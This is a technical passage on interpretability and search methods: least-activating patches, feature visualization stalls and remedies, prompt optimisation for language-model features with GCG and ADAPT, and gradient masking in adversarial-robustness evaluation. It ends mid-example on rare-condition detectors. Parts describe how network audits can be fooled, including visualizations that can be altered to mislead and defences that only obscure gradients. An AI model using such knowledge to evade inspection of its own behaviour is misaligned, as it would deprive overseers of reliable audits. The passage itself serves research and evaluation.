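The least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random ones, although they covered only a corner of the image and left the original object mostly visible. An older method labels neurons with logical formulas that can include "not". Patches showing the method's "not" concepts had no more effect than random patches. In that method, "not" means only that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with the concept, which is also true of any concept the neuron ignores.

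The difference between the least activating patches and random ones was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because almost any neuron with negative weights has some input that lowers its activation, and a statistically significant effect can be small.

A better measure of importance is whether suppression changes the network's prediction. For each photo that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the predicted class for 84% of photos, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches also contain evidence for other classes. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress,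 the prediction changed for 8.2% of photos, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore came from activations that the patches raised. The remaining difference may understate the role of absences, since the researchers chose the patches to suppress only one channel.

Absences seem to matter most for telling similar classes apart. In one example, parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress a channel that detects Border Collies. Hesse and colleagues report the same pattern across several channels, but they picked the three clearest of eight patches by hand for each example, and the full sets also included other concepts.

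### A bias that depends on something missing

A network can also learn a misleading rule based on the absence of a feature. In one collection of skin photos, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this correlation by adding a patch to every benign training image and none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images can learn that a patch means "benign", that no patch means "malignant", or both.

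The usual correction penalises attribution to the patch when explaining the "benign" output. This discourages the first rule but not the second. Hesse and colleagues added a penalty on the patch's attribution for the "malignant" output, calculated on the same benign images. The average accuracy on new images was:

| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
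| No correction | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty for the "benign" output | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Penalty for both outputs | 89% | 59% | 81% |

A network trained without any patches also scored 81% on images without patches, which Hesse and colleagues take as a sign that the correction removed the bias. The middle column suggests that some bias remained. With both penalties, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. With only the usual penalty, it recognised 17% of malignant lesions with a patch.

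When only half of the training images had the bias, the second penalty raised accuracy on reversed patches from 46% to 64%, but in a vision transformer trained with the full bias, accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. The method also roughly doubled the computation, and someone must first notice the patches and mark where they are.

### What a negative score proves

Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative non-target score does not by itself prove an encoded absence. Gradients are noisy, and an encoded absence is defined by what happens when the concept is added or removed, which attribution doesn't test. Removing something from a photo also requires putting something else in its place, so a negative score indicates an encoded absence only if the replacement would be neutral.

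The background of negative scores can be large. In the researchers' own measurements on malignant skin images without a patch, the negative scores for the "malignant" output added up to 927 on average. The total rose to 1,469 after they inserted a patch, so 927 of the 1,469 would have been there without it.

Inserting the concept and measuring the activation is more direct. In the same test, inserting it lowered the average "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73. In a simpler network trained to detect whether an image contains a green pixel, inserting a green pixel lowered the "no green pixel" output from 0.22 to −0.11.

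Insertion requires a candidate concept, however, and finding one by attribution takes a lot of compute when there are many classes. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes on every image would take 1,000 times as many maps as usual. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the least activating patches first, then calculating non-target scores only on the images that contain them. These images had an average negative score of 178, compared with 112 for random images.

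### Images that excite and inhibit a feature at once

Minimising the pre-activation can find inputs that do little to explain why a negative weight exists. In the opening example, the pre-activation p − 2q is −2 when p = 0 and q = 1, compared with −1 when both are 1. But when p = 0, h would be inactive even without q, so the suppression makes a difference only when p is also active.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, look for "tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature's pre-activation, then add up the positive and negative products separately. An image with totals of 0.1 and −5 has a very low pre-activation, but the feature would barely fire even without the inhibition. A tense image, with totals of 5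 and −5.5 for example, has a pre-activation only slightly below zero, and the feature would fire strongly without the inhibition.

This also avoids the zero gradient at v = 0, because the units that inhibit the feature are active on a tense image. Hesse and colleagues created similar conditions by pasting suppressing patches into photos that strongly activated a channel, so their ImageNet results don't depend on inputs where the channel would have been inactive without the patches.

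Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to a curve-detecting unit in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some tense images contained a curve with the preferred orientation in one place and a curve with an opposing orientation in another, so the inhibition was easy to understand. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot. To separate them, the researchers synthesised one image that exaggerates the exciting part and another that exaggerates the inhibiting part.

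They also tested whether people can understand the most inhibiting images. They showed 48 participants six images that strongly activated a feature, then asked them to pick another activating image and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. Participants did well at finding activating images for features from every layer tested. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer, where it is often roughly the activating image with its colours reversed, than in the middle and late layers. A least activating patch for a late-layer neuron may therefore suppress it reliably without suggesting an obvious concept to a person.

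One problem with tense images is that negative weights may serve only to cancel interference between unrelated features that overlap. Hamblin and colleagues showed this with small networks that calculate the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

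Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1. In its deeper layers, the images with the largest combined excitation and inhibition were often the same for many features. Some ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of 20 randomly sampled features, and these typically showed one clear object, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. For most of those features, the inhibition probably reflects overlap between representations rather than a concept whose absence matters.

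## Feature visualization that starts in a flat region

Feature visualization synthesises an input that strongly activates a chosen unit, to show what the unit responds to. The usual method, activation maximization, keeps the network's weights fixed and treats the input as the variable. It starts from an image of random noise and repeats one update:

x ← R(x + μ · ∇f(x))

Here f(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, ∇f(x) is its gradient with respect to the pixels, μ is the step size and R is a regularization step, such as a slight blur.

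Without regularization, the search tends to produce noisy, fine-grained patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reduce this noise by randomly shifting, scaling and rotating the image at each step. They also adjust the image's coarse and fine wave patterns (its Fourier components) instead of its individual pixels. They optimized each image for 2,560 steps.

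Every step follows the gradient, so a search that starts where the gradient is zero has no direction to move in.

### An inactive start

Take a unit that reads two pixels with values from 0 to 1:

z = x₁ + x₂ − 1

a = ReLU(z)

At the starting image (0.2, 0.3), z is −0.5 and the activation a is 0. The slope of a with respect to each pixel is also zero, so plain gradient ascent leaves the image at (0.2, 0.3) however many steps it takes. Two white pixels, (1, 1), would give an activation of 1.

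In a wide network, the target unit's own ReLU is the most likely cause of a complete stall, because the units in a layer are very rarely all inactive at once. Targets that cover many units stall less easily. A channel, for example, usually has a gradient if it is active anywhere in the image. Random shifts can also help, since a unit that is inactive on one version of the image may be active on another.

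A partial stall is harder to notice. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) illustrates this with a function that sums the ReLU of every pixel. Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), so the best image is entirely white. If four pixels start at 0.5, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, gradient ascent raises the first and third to 1 but never moves the other two. The total ends at 2, half the true maximum. The search seems to have worked because the activation rose and the image changed, and the dark pixels left over from the starting noise look like part of the pattern that maximizes the function.

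### Restoring the gradient at the start

The simplest remedy is to maximise the pre-activation, z. In the two-pixel example, z has a slope of 1 with respect to each pixel. With a step size of 0.05, each step therefore raises z by 0.1, and the unit switches on after about five steps.

Similarly, researchers who visualise a class usually maximise its logit instead of its softmax probability. Olah and colleagues got better images this way. Saturation may be part of the reason, because softmax is almost flat for a class that starts with a very low probability. The standard explanation, however, is that a search can raise a probability by weakening the other classes. If there are only two classes and both have a logit of 2, lowering the other class's logit to −2 raises the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.98 without adding any evidence for the target.

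Using the pre-activation doesn't help if an earlier inactive unit blocks the gradient. Suppose the target is a second unit, t = ReLU(2a − 0.5). At (0.2, 0.3) its pre-activation is −0.5, but the gradient of this pre-activation with respect to the pixels is still zero because a is inactive.

Lucid, the library that Olah and colleagues released, handles this case with a redirected ReLU. A PyTorch library called visual reimplements it as follows. The forward pass uses an ordinary ReLU. In the backward pass, the code checks whether an image's whole gradient through a ReLU layer is zero. If it is, the code lets the gradient through inactive units as if their slope were 1, but only where this would raise their pre-activations, because lowering a negative pre-activation would leave the unit's output at zero.

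With this rule, t passes a gradient of 1 back to its pre-activation, the weight of 2 doubles it, and a passes it on, so each pixel gets a gradient of 2. If the weight were −2, the pixels' gradients would still be zero. This is sensible, because raising a would only push t further below zero. A second version of the rule covers units whose output is capped at 6, which are also flat at the top.

The redirection lasts for the first 16 steps. If the target is a and the step size is 0.01, z rises by 0.02 per step and reaches only −0.18 by the time the ordinary ReLU returns, so the search stalls again. The redirected ReLU also doesn't fix partial stalls. In the four-pixel example, the two active pixels keep the layer's gradient above zero, so the redirection never starts and the other two pixels stay dark.

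Another option is to start from an image that already activates the unit. Olah and colleagues describe earlier work that started from a variety of dataset images, though its purpose was to reveal the different kinds of input that activate one unit. The result depends partly on the starting image, because the search climbs to a nearby maximum. If no image in the dataset activates the unit, no such starting image is available.

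### A different slope in the backward pass

Linse and colleagues propose a more general remedy, ProxyGrad. It keeps the ordinary ReLU in the forward pass but gives negative pre-activations a positive slope s in the backward pass, for every unit and at every step. Like a straight-through estimator, it leaves the function unchanged but replaces part of its gradient.

With s = 0.075, the two dark pixels in the four-pixel example get a gradient of 0.075. They brighten slowly until they cross zero, then at full speed, and the total reaches 4. In a deep network, each inactive unit on a path multiplies the gradient by s again, so about 0.6% of the gradient remains after two of them.

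Linse and colleagues tested ProxyGrad on the class outputs of ResNet18, an image classifier, starting from noise on a grey background. These are the approximate mean activations, measured in the original network:

| Steps | Regularization | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | blur and small rotations | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | none | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | blur and small rotations | 100 | 130 |

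Every step had the same length, so the gains come from better directions, not larger gradients. Without regularization, ProxyGrad's lead shrinks from 25% to 10% with more steps, so part of its advantage there is speed. With regularization, it still leads by about 30% after 500 steps.

The ordinary search never stalled completely in these tests, so they show that ProxyGrad helps when some of the gradient is missing, but not that it helps when there is no gradient at all. A higher activation doesn't guarantee a more informative image. Linse and colleagues found the ProxyGrad images clearer and less noisy, but they judged this by eye.

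Using the leaky slope in both the forward and backward passes generally worked worse than using the ordinary gradient. Changing both passes alters the network's activations as well as its gradients, so the search optimises an image for a different function.

A proxy slope can also be too high. At s = 0.3, ProxyGrad's image for the class "poncho" filled with something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues suspect that a part of the network that processes faces dominated the gradient. They recommend trying several slopes.

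### When the proxy finds the true maximum

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a proxy slope can lead to a better maximum. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−0.2x)

for x between −1 and 1. This function has a peak of 1 at x = 1 and a lower peak of 0.2 at x = −1. At x = −0.5 the true slope is −0.2, so ordinary gradient ascent goes to the lower peak. With a proxy slope of 0.3, the inactive first ReLU contributes +0.3, the total becomes +0.1, and the search climbs to the higher peak. A proxy slope of 0.1 is too small to change the direction.

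The same correction can also lead away from the best input. Consider

y = ReLU(−x) + 5 · ReLU(x − 0.9)

which has its highest peak, 1, at x = −1 and a lower one, 0.5, at x = 1. From x = −0.5, the ordinary gradient goes straight to the higher peak. A proxy slope of 0.3 adds 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for the inactive second ReLU, which turns the total slope from −1 into +0.5, so the search ends at the lower peak. The proxy takes into account the large weight of 5, but not how far away the ReLU's threshold is or how little room is left beyond it.

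A proxy slope helps when switching on the inactive units it favours would add more activation than the search loses by turning toward them. Researchers can check this afterwards, because the forward pass still computes the real activation. They can run the search with several slopes and starting images, including an ordinary run with s = 0, and keep the image with the highest activation. This comparison shows when a proxy has led to a worse result, but it can't prove that any run reached the true maximum.

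### Units that are silent on all data

If one of these searches makes a dead unit fire, some input can activate the unit, but it may still do nothing on real inputs. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(p + q − 1.5), where p and q are between 0 and 1 and detect a midday sky and a starry sky, respectively. A synthetic image can contain both skies and activate the unit. If no photo activates it, removing the unit would not change the network's output on any photo. A failed search does not prove that the unit is dead on all inputs, because the search may have stalled.

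Methods that don't use gradients can also find inputs that activate seemingly dead features. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,850 SAE features of the language model Gemma-2 2B that a public database listed as dead. For each feature, they identified the tokens it makes more or less likely in the model's output. They then tried 1,450 random combinations of these tokens as inputs, along with 150 sentences that another language model wrote to match the feature's description.

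In the residual stream (the running total of all layers' outputs), 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% in feed-forward blocks. Many of the residual-stream features were therefore "dead" only because the dataset lacked the right text. It is less clear how much they matter, because about 73% of the revived features responded to a single token placed directly after the start-of-text marker. Some of them might detect that token only at the beginning of a text, a position that occurs once per document.

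### Whether visualizations show how a network processes photos

A visualization can also mislead when the unit is active on real data and the search succeeds. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether visualizations and photos activate the same units in the image classifier Inception-V1. They visualized units in the last layer because each of these should respond to one known class. If the visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photos of cats do.

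For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause, then rescaled it so that 0 is the typical similarity between photos from different classes and 1 is the typical similarity between photos from the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations scored close to 0 when compared with photos of their own class, so a photo of a cat was about as similar to a photo of a pizza as to the network's "cat" visualization. The similarity rose only in the last third.

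Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may have unusual edges and textures and still depict the right object, so a mismatch in the earliest layers could be harmless. But the mismatch continued into middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. Some similarity in the last layers is expected however the network processed the image, because the search maximised a last-layer unit. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The main test covers only one network and one visualization method. Others can apply it to new methods, though passing it would not prove a method reliable.

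Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that would remain even if every search found the true maximum. Suppose someone knows a unit f's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and has visualizations of the inputs that produce them. To predict f(x) for a new input x, they could guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. No other way of using the two visualizations guarantees a smaller error if all one knows is that f is a neural network, even a trained one. The same is true if f is known to be piecewise linear, or to be monotonic (never falling as its inputs rise). They also prove that the visualizations cannot even guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

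For example, suppose f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It might stay near 0 until x = 0.99, or already be near 1 at x = 0.01. Both versions have the same highest and lowest points, but at x = 0.5 one is nearly 0 and the other nearly 1. If f is known to be a straight line, the two points determine it, and f(0.5) must be 0.5. With two inputs, the highest and lowest points don't determine even a linear f. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they equal 0.9 and 0.1.

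These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often units in ordinary trained networks behave so differently from what their visualizations suggest. Someone with access to a network can change it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photos stays almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against using visualizations to audit a model that someone else trained. They still consider the method useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them, and recommend combining it with dataset examples.

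### Searching a dataset instead

Searching a dataset for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly takes only forward passes, so a zero gradient cannot stall it. The same forward passes can also show which inputs activate the unit weakly or moderately, whereas activation maximization produces only extreme cases.

Searching a dataset for the examples that most strongly activate a unit has the disadvantage of finding only what the dataset contains. If every photo of snow in the dataset also contains a dog, you can't tell from the strongest examples which of the two the unit detects. Optimization can separate the snow from the dog because it adds only what raises the activation.

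Synthesised images and dataset examples work well together. For one unit in GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), Olah and colleagues first synthesised an image that suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then synthesised several images at once, penalising similarity between them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur.

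Whole images can be uninformative when a feature responds to a small area. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often activate on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it shows the patches with the strongest activations instead of whole images.

Dataset search is also more efficient for large surveys, because one pass over the data can serve thousands of features, while synthesis needs a separate search for each. In the language-model experiments in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), one search took about 80 seconds on a single GPU, so a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 15 days. For a handful of features, or for an unusual target such as a combination of two features, synthesis may need less computation than running the model over a large dataset.

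### Vision transformers

Activation maximization works on vision transformers, but the images are harder to interpret than those from convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the same 1,000-step search to one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and three convolutional networks. All four produced recognisable features for classes such as "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more abstract and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention combining information from the whole image.

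For the transformer's intermediate layers, they maximised single entries of a layer's output vector. These entries have no activation function, so maximising one cannot stall the way maximising an inactive ReLU unit does.

*VITAL* (2025) includes two versions of ViT-L, a larger transformer, among its test models. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) synthesises an image for the group of neurons that contributed to a prediction, as one step in explaining the prediction in words. To keep the image natural, it holds the strength of each spatial frequency constant and changes only the phase.

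### Language models

Text consists of separate tokens, so a search cannot change a prompt by a small amount. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that came from research on adversarial prompts, uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap. If e is the vector of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, then

estimated change in activation = (e′ − e) · ∂f/∂e

GCG tries a random sample of the swaps with the best estimates and keeps the one that works best. The formula has the same form as attribution patching and the same weakness, because replacing a token is a large change. If f is the activation of an SAE feature that is off and has a slope of zero, every swap gets an estimate of 0, including one that inserts the word the feature detects.

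Cardoso and colleagues tested how informative these estimates are on features of Gemma 2 2B. Among the swaps GCG sampled, those that improved the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, but the largest improvements were more common near the top. The estimates are therefore noisy but not useless. The estimates often ranked helpful punctuation and formatting tokens very low.

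Starting from a prompt the model had generated led to higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Even runs from the same prompt reached very different final activations, with a median spread of 20% of the feature's highest activation in the dataset.

ADAPT, the paper's own method, therefore starts without gradients. It extends many short prompts with tokens that are likely under the model and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It then mixes gradient-guided token swaps with swaps based on the model's predictions, and develops three groups of prompts separately so that variations of one prompt don't replace all the others. On 486 features, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG in 70.4% of cases and than BEAST, a gradient-free search, in 84.0%. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which suggests that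 gradients are worth keeping as one source of candidates. The experiments don't separate failures caused by zero gradients from those caused by noise or local maxima.

Unlike unregularized images, prompts could be informative without looking natural. Three raters scored how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature detects. For GCG, which often produces gibberish, the scores correlated at 0.645 with the activation the prompt reached. Adding a penalty for unnatural text did not noticeably improve the scores.

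A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck even if it estimates the effect of every change exactly. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, note that improving a prompt may require changing several tokens together. Take a feature that fires only on "hot dog" and the prompt "a big cat". Changing "big" to "hot" leaves the feature at 0, and so does changing "cat" to "dog". To get past such points, they periodically have a language model rewrite the candidate prompts, or keep the tokens that activate the feature most and have a second model fill in most of the others. The gradient-guided search then continues from the new text.

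## Adversarial search when the loss gives no direction

Adversarial search, which looks for inputs that make a model fail, can stall in a flat region just as feature visualization can. The stall is harder to notice than in feature visualization, where it leaves a poor image, because a stalled search finds no failures, as would a search on a robust model.

An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model gets right. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is 0.031, about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

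The most popular search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x ← P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and P moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Despite its name, the method is meant to increase the loss, because a higher loss means a worse answer.

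Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the search. This is only an upper bound, since the search may have missed some adversarial examples. In gradient masking, the search misses them because the model's gradients don't lead to them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) contrasts masking with real robustness using a point near a decision boundary. Real robustness moves the boundary away from the point, whereas masking leaves the boundary close and turns the gradient in another direction.

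### When a confident model has no usable gradient

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class. With two classes, let z_y be the logit of the correct class, z_o the logit of the other class, and m = z_y − z_o the margin between them. Then

L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

∇L = (∇z_o − ∇z_y) / (1 + eᵐ)

The numerator is the direction that favours the wrong class, and dividing by 1 + eᵐ shrinks it. At a margin of m = 30, the gradient is about 10⁻¹³ times the numerator. PGD can still work because it uses only the sign of each entry, so a tiny gradient produces the same step as a large one.

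If the gradient for a pixel is exactly zero, a sign-based attack leaves that pixel unchanged. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient underflows to zero at margins above roughly 104. Some hardware and software treat anything below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ as zero, which lowers the cutoff to about 87.

Rounding can cause trouble much earlier. Software computes the gradient as a sum of two terms, one for each class:

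∇L = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + p_o · ∇z_o

where p_y and p_o are the two probabilities. Above a margin of about 17, p_y is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the first term vanishes. The second survives because 32-bit numbers can be much closer to 0 than to 1. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises z_y by 3 per unit and z_o by 1. The attack should darken this pixel, because 1 − 3 is negative. With the first term gone, the computed gradient is positive and the attack brightens it. Taking the sign then turns a tiny rounding error into a full step in the wrong direction.

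*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined a proposal to protect networks by driving their activations deep into saturation. The protected networks resisted a one-step attack based on the gradient's sign only because of the limits of computer arithmetic. A simple change that made the gradient estimates more stable was enough for the attack to work again.

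Masking can also arise in an undefended model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles on voting ballots from empty ones. The task is easy, so some of the models became extremely confident. The gradient was exactly zero for one ballot mark with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, but nonzero for a similar mark with a margin of 36.6.

The paper attacked each model with cross-entropy and with a loss that uses only the difference between the logits, z_o − z_y. This difference has a slope of +1 or −1 with respect to each logit, however confident the model is. For one of the networks, ResNet-20, the robust accuracy was:

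| Training images | Loss | Limit 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

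A limit of 255/255 lets the attack replace the image with any other, so no classifier can be robust there. Yet the cross-entropy attack found no failures in the model trained on clear marks. For that model, all 1,000 clear test marks had a zero gradient at the first step. For the model trained on both kinds of marks, only 179 of 1,000 did, so the attack probably met much of its difficulty with that model later in the search. With a linear classifier, which never had a zero gradient on these marks, the two losses gave identical results.

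In the model trained on clear marks, neither the cross-entropy attack nor the attack on logit differences found any failures at limits of 4/255 and 8/255, so zero gradients did not make every cross-entropy result wrong.

### Losses that don't saturate

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 1,000 doesn't change the top class, but it can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published image classifier for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness.

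A plain logit difference avoids saturation but still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels any rescaling. This version needs at least three classes, so the ballot experiments had to use the plain difference.

For most published defences, the choice of loss matters less than it did for the ballots. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under Croce and Hein's best standard version of PGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the logit difference. The choice matters far more for a few of these models.

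Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but first rescales the logits so that the margin equals a chosen number t. For an attack that has not yet succeeded on two classes with an original margin of Δ, the factor in front of ∇z_o − ∇z_y becomes

(t/Δ) / (1 + eᵗ)

For the ballot mark with a margin of 97.8, t = 1 gives a factor of about 0.003 instead of zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replace t = 1 with the value that minimises the worst-case rounding error. They report stronger attacks than with the other losses on three image datasets. With two classes, the best t is about 1.28, which increases the factor by only 3 to 4% over t = 1, so most of the benefit comes from the rescaling itself rather than the choice of t.

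### Defences that obscured their own gradients

In 2018, masking turned out to explain most of a whole year's defences at a leading conference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, leaving out those with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design masks the gradient. They distinguish three kinds:

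- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step or numerical error. (Balduzzi and colleagues used "shattering" more narrowly, for gradients that vary almost at random between neighbouring inputs.)
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence adds randomness, so one gradient is a poor guide to the average behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back in many times, which makes it act like an extremely deep network.

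Athalye and colleagues have a different remedy for each kind. For a non-differentiable step, they generalise the straight-through estimator, taking the slope from any smooth function that approximates the step. For randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws. For repeated computation, they rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long chain.

With these changes they broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies of 0 to 9%, and the seventh partially, leaving 55%. The other two defences trained the model on adversarial examples and showed no sign of gradient obfuscation. Their accuracies under attack were 47% and 15%, so an unmasked gradient doesn't imply strong robustness.

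Gradient masking can occur without anyone designing it. Differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about any one training example by capping each example's gradient and adding noise. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained small networks on handwritten digits this way. For one architecture with a high cap and a lot of noise, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about 10 steps and never reached 100%, while a second architecture with the same settings showed no such plateau. Earlier work had taken results like the first as evidence that private training can also improve robustness, but Boenisch and colleagues attribute them to masking.

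### A gradient that points the wrong way

A gradient can be large, correct and still useless for the search. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe what happens when one of the two terms in a logit difference outweighs the other. A simplified version of their example has a single input x, which starts at 0 and may move as far as −2 or 2:

z_y = 2 − x

z_o = −0.5x + 4 · ReLU(−x − 1)

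At x = 0, z_y = 2 and z_o = 0, so the model is right. The slope of z_o − z_y is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the search moves to x = 2, where z_y = 0 and z_o = −1 and the model is still right. At x = −2, z_y = 4 and z_o = 5, so the model is wrong. The search goes the wrong way because the ReLU that would raise z_o is inactive at x = 0, so its weight of 4 contributes nothing to the slope there.

Following z_o alone works here because its slope of −0.5 leads to x = −2. Random restarts would also help, since the ReLU is active at any starting point below −1.

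Ma and colleagues attack the two terms separately, then attack their difference. Of 17 defended models, 6 had imbalanced gradients, and the new attack lowered the measured robustness of those 6 by more than 2% compared with the best previous single attack. They name label smoothing, a training technique that discourages extreme confidence, as a major cause of the imbalance, so label smoothing can reduce saturation but create another problem for the same search.

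### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list behaviours that suggest masking, and Boenisch and colleagues use a slightly longer list. Most of them come from comparing searches that ought to rank in a known order:

- A search without gradients finds more failures than one with gradients, although the gradient search has more information.
- One large gradient step works better than many small ones, or extra steps don't help.
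- Allowing larger changes doesn't produce more failures.
- Unlimited changes don't always succeed, although the attack could turn every image into the same grey square.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.

Gomes measured several of these on classifiers of small photos. The table gives accuracies at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The gradient-free search estimates slopes from the outputs at many nearby points, without backpropagation. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines three gradient-based attacks with a different gradient-free attack.

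| Model | No attack | One gradient step | 25 gradient steps | Gradient-free search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on multi-step attacks | 66% | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| Trained on large one-step attacks | 71% | 77% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained with clipped gradients | 93% | 54% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76% | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |

Stronger attacks found more failures in the first model, as expected. The second model was more accurate under a one-step attack than on clean images, but a 25-step attack defeated it completely. Gomes found that in masked models the loss rises sharply close to the input and then falls again, so a single long step overshoots the peak.

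In the last row, the 25-step and gradient-free searches agreed almost exactly, but this doesn't rule out masking. Each lowered accuracy by only about 18 percentage points, while AutoAttack lowered it by 52.5. Ma and colleagues found strongly imbalanced gradients in this defence and others, and they argue that the usual tests for obfuscated gradients can't detect imbalance. In Gomes's results, one test did detect it, since unlimited changes still left an accuracy of 4%, but a tester could easily dismiss such a small number.

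Some researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence doesn't rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights. Against PGD attacks with changes of up to 4/255, the defence appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

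Popovic and colleagues took the claim that the defence passes all five tests from the paper that proposed the defence. The counterexample shows that passing the tests does not rule out masking, though failing one is still useful evidence of it. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the list and expect even the longer list to miss some cases.

The tests are limited because each one compares particular searches, which may all miss the same failure. One adversarial example is enough to show that a model is vulnerable, but showing that it is robust requires ruling out every allowed input. A certified defence does this by calculating a bound on how far the outputs can move. The same asymmetry applies to proving that a silent neuron is alive or dead.

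### A condition that one input in a million meets

So far, the missed failures lay close to ordinary inputs. Some behaviours may instead depend on a rare combination of conditions. Take a detector that reads 20 bits, each 0 or 1:

D = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

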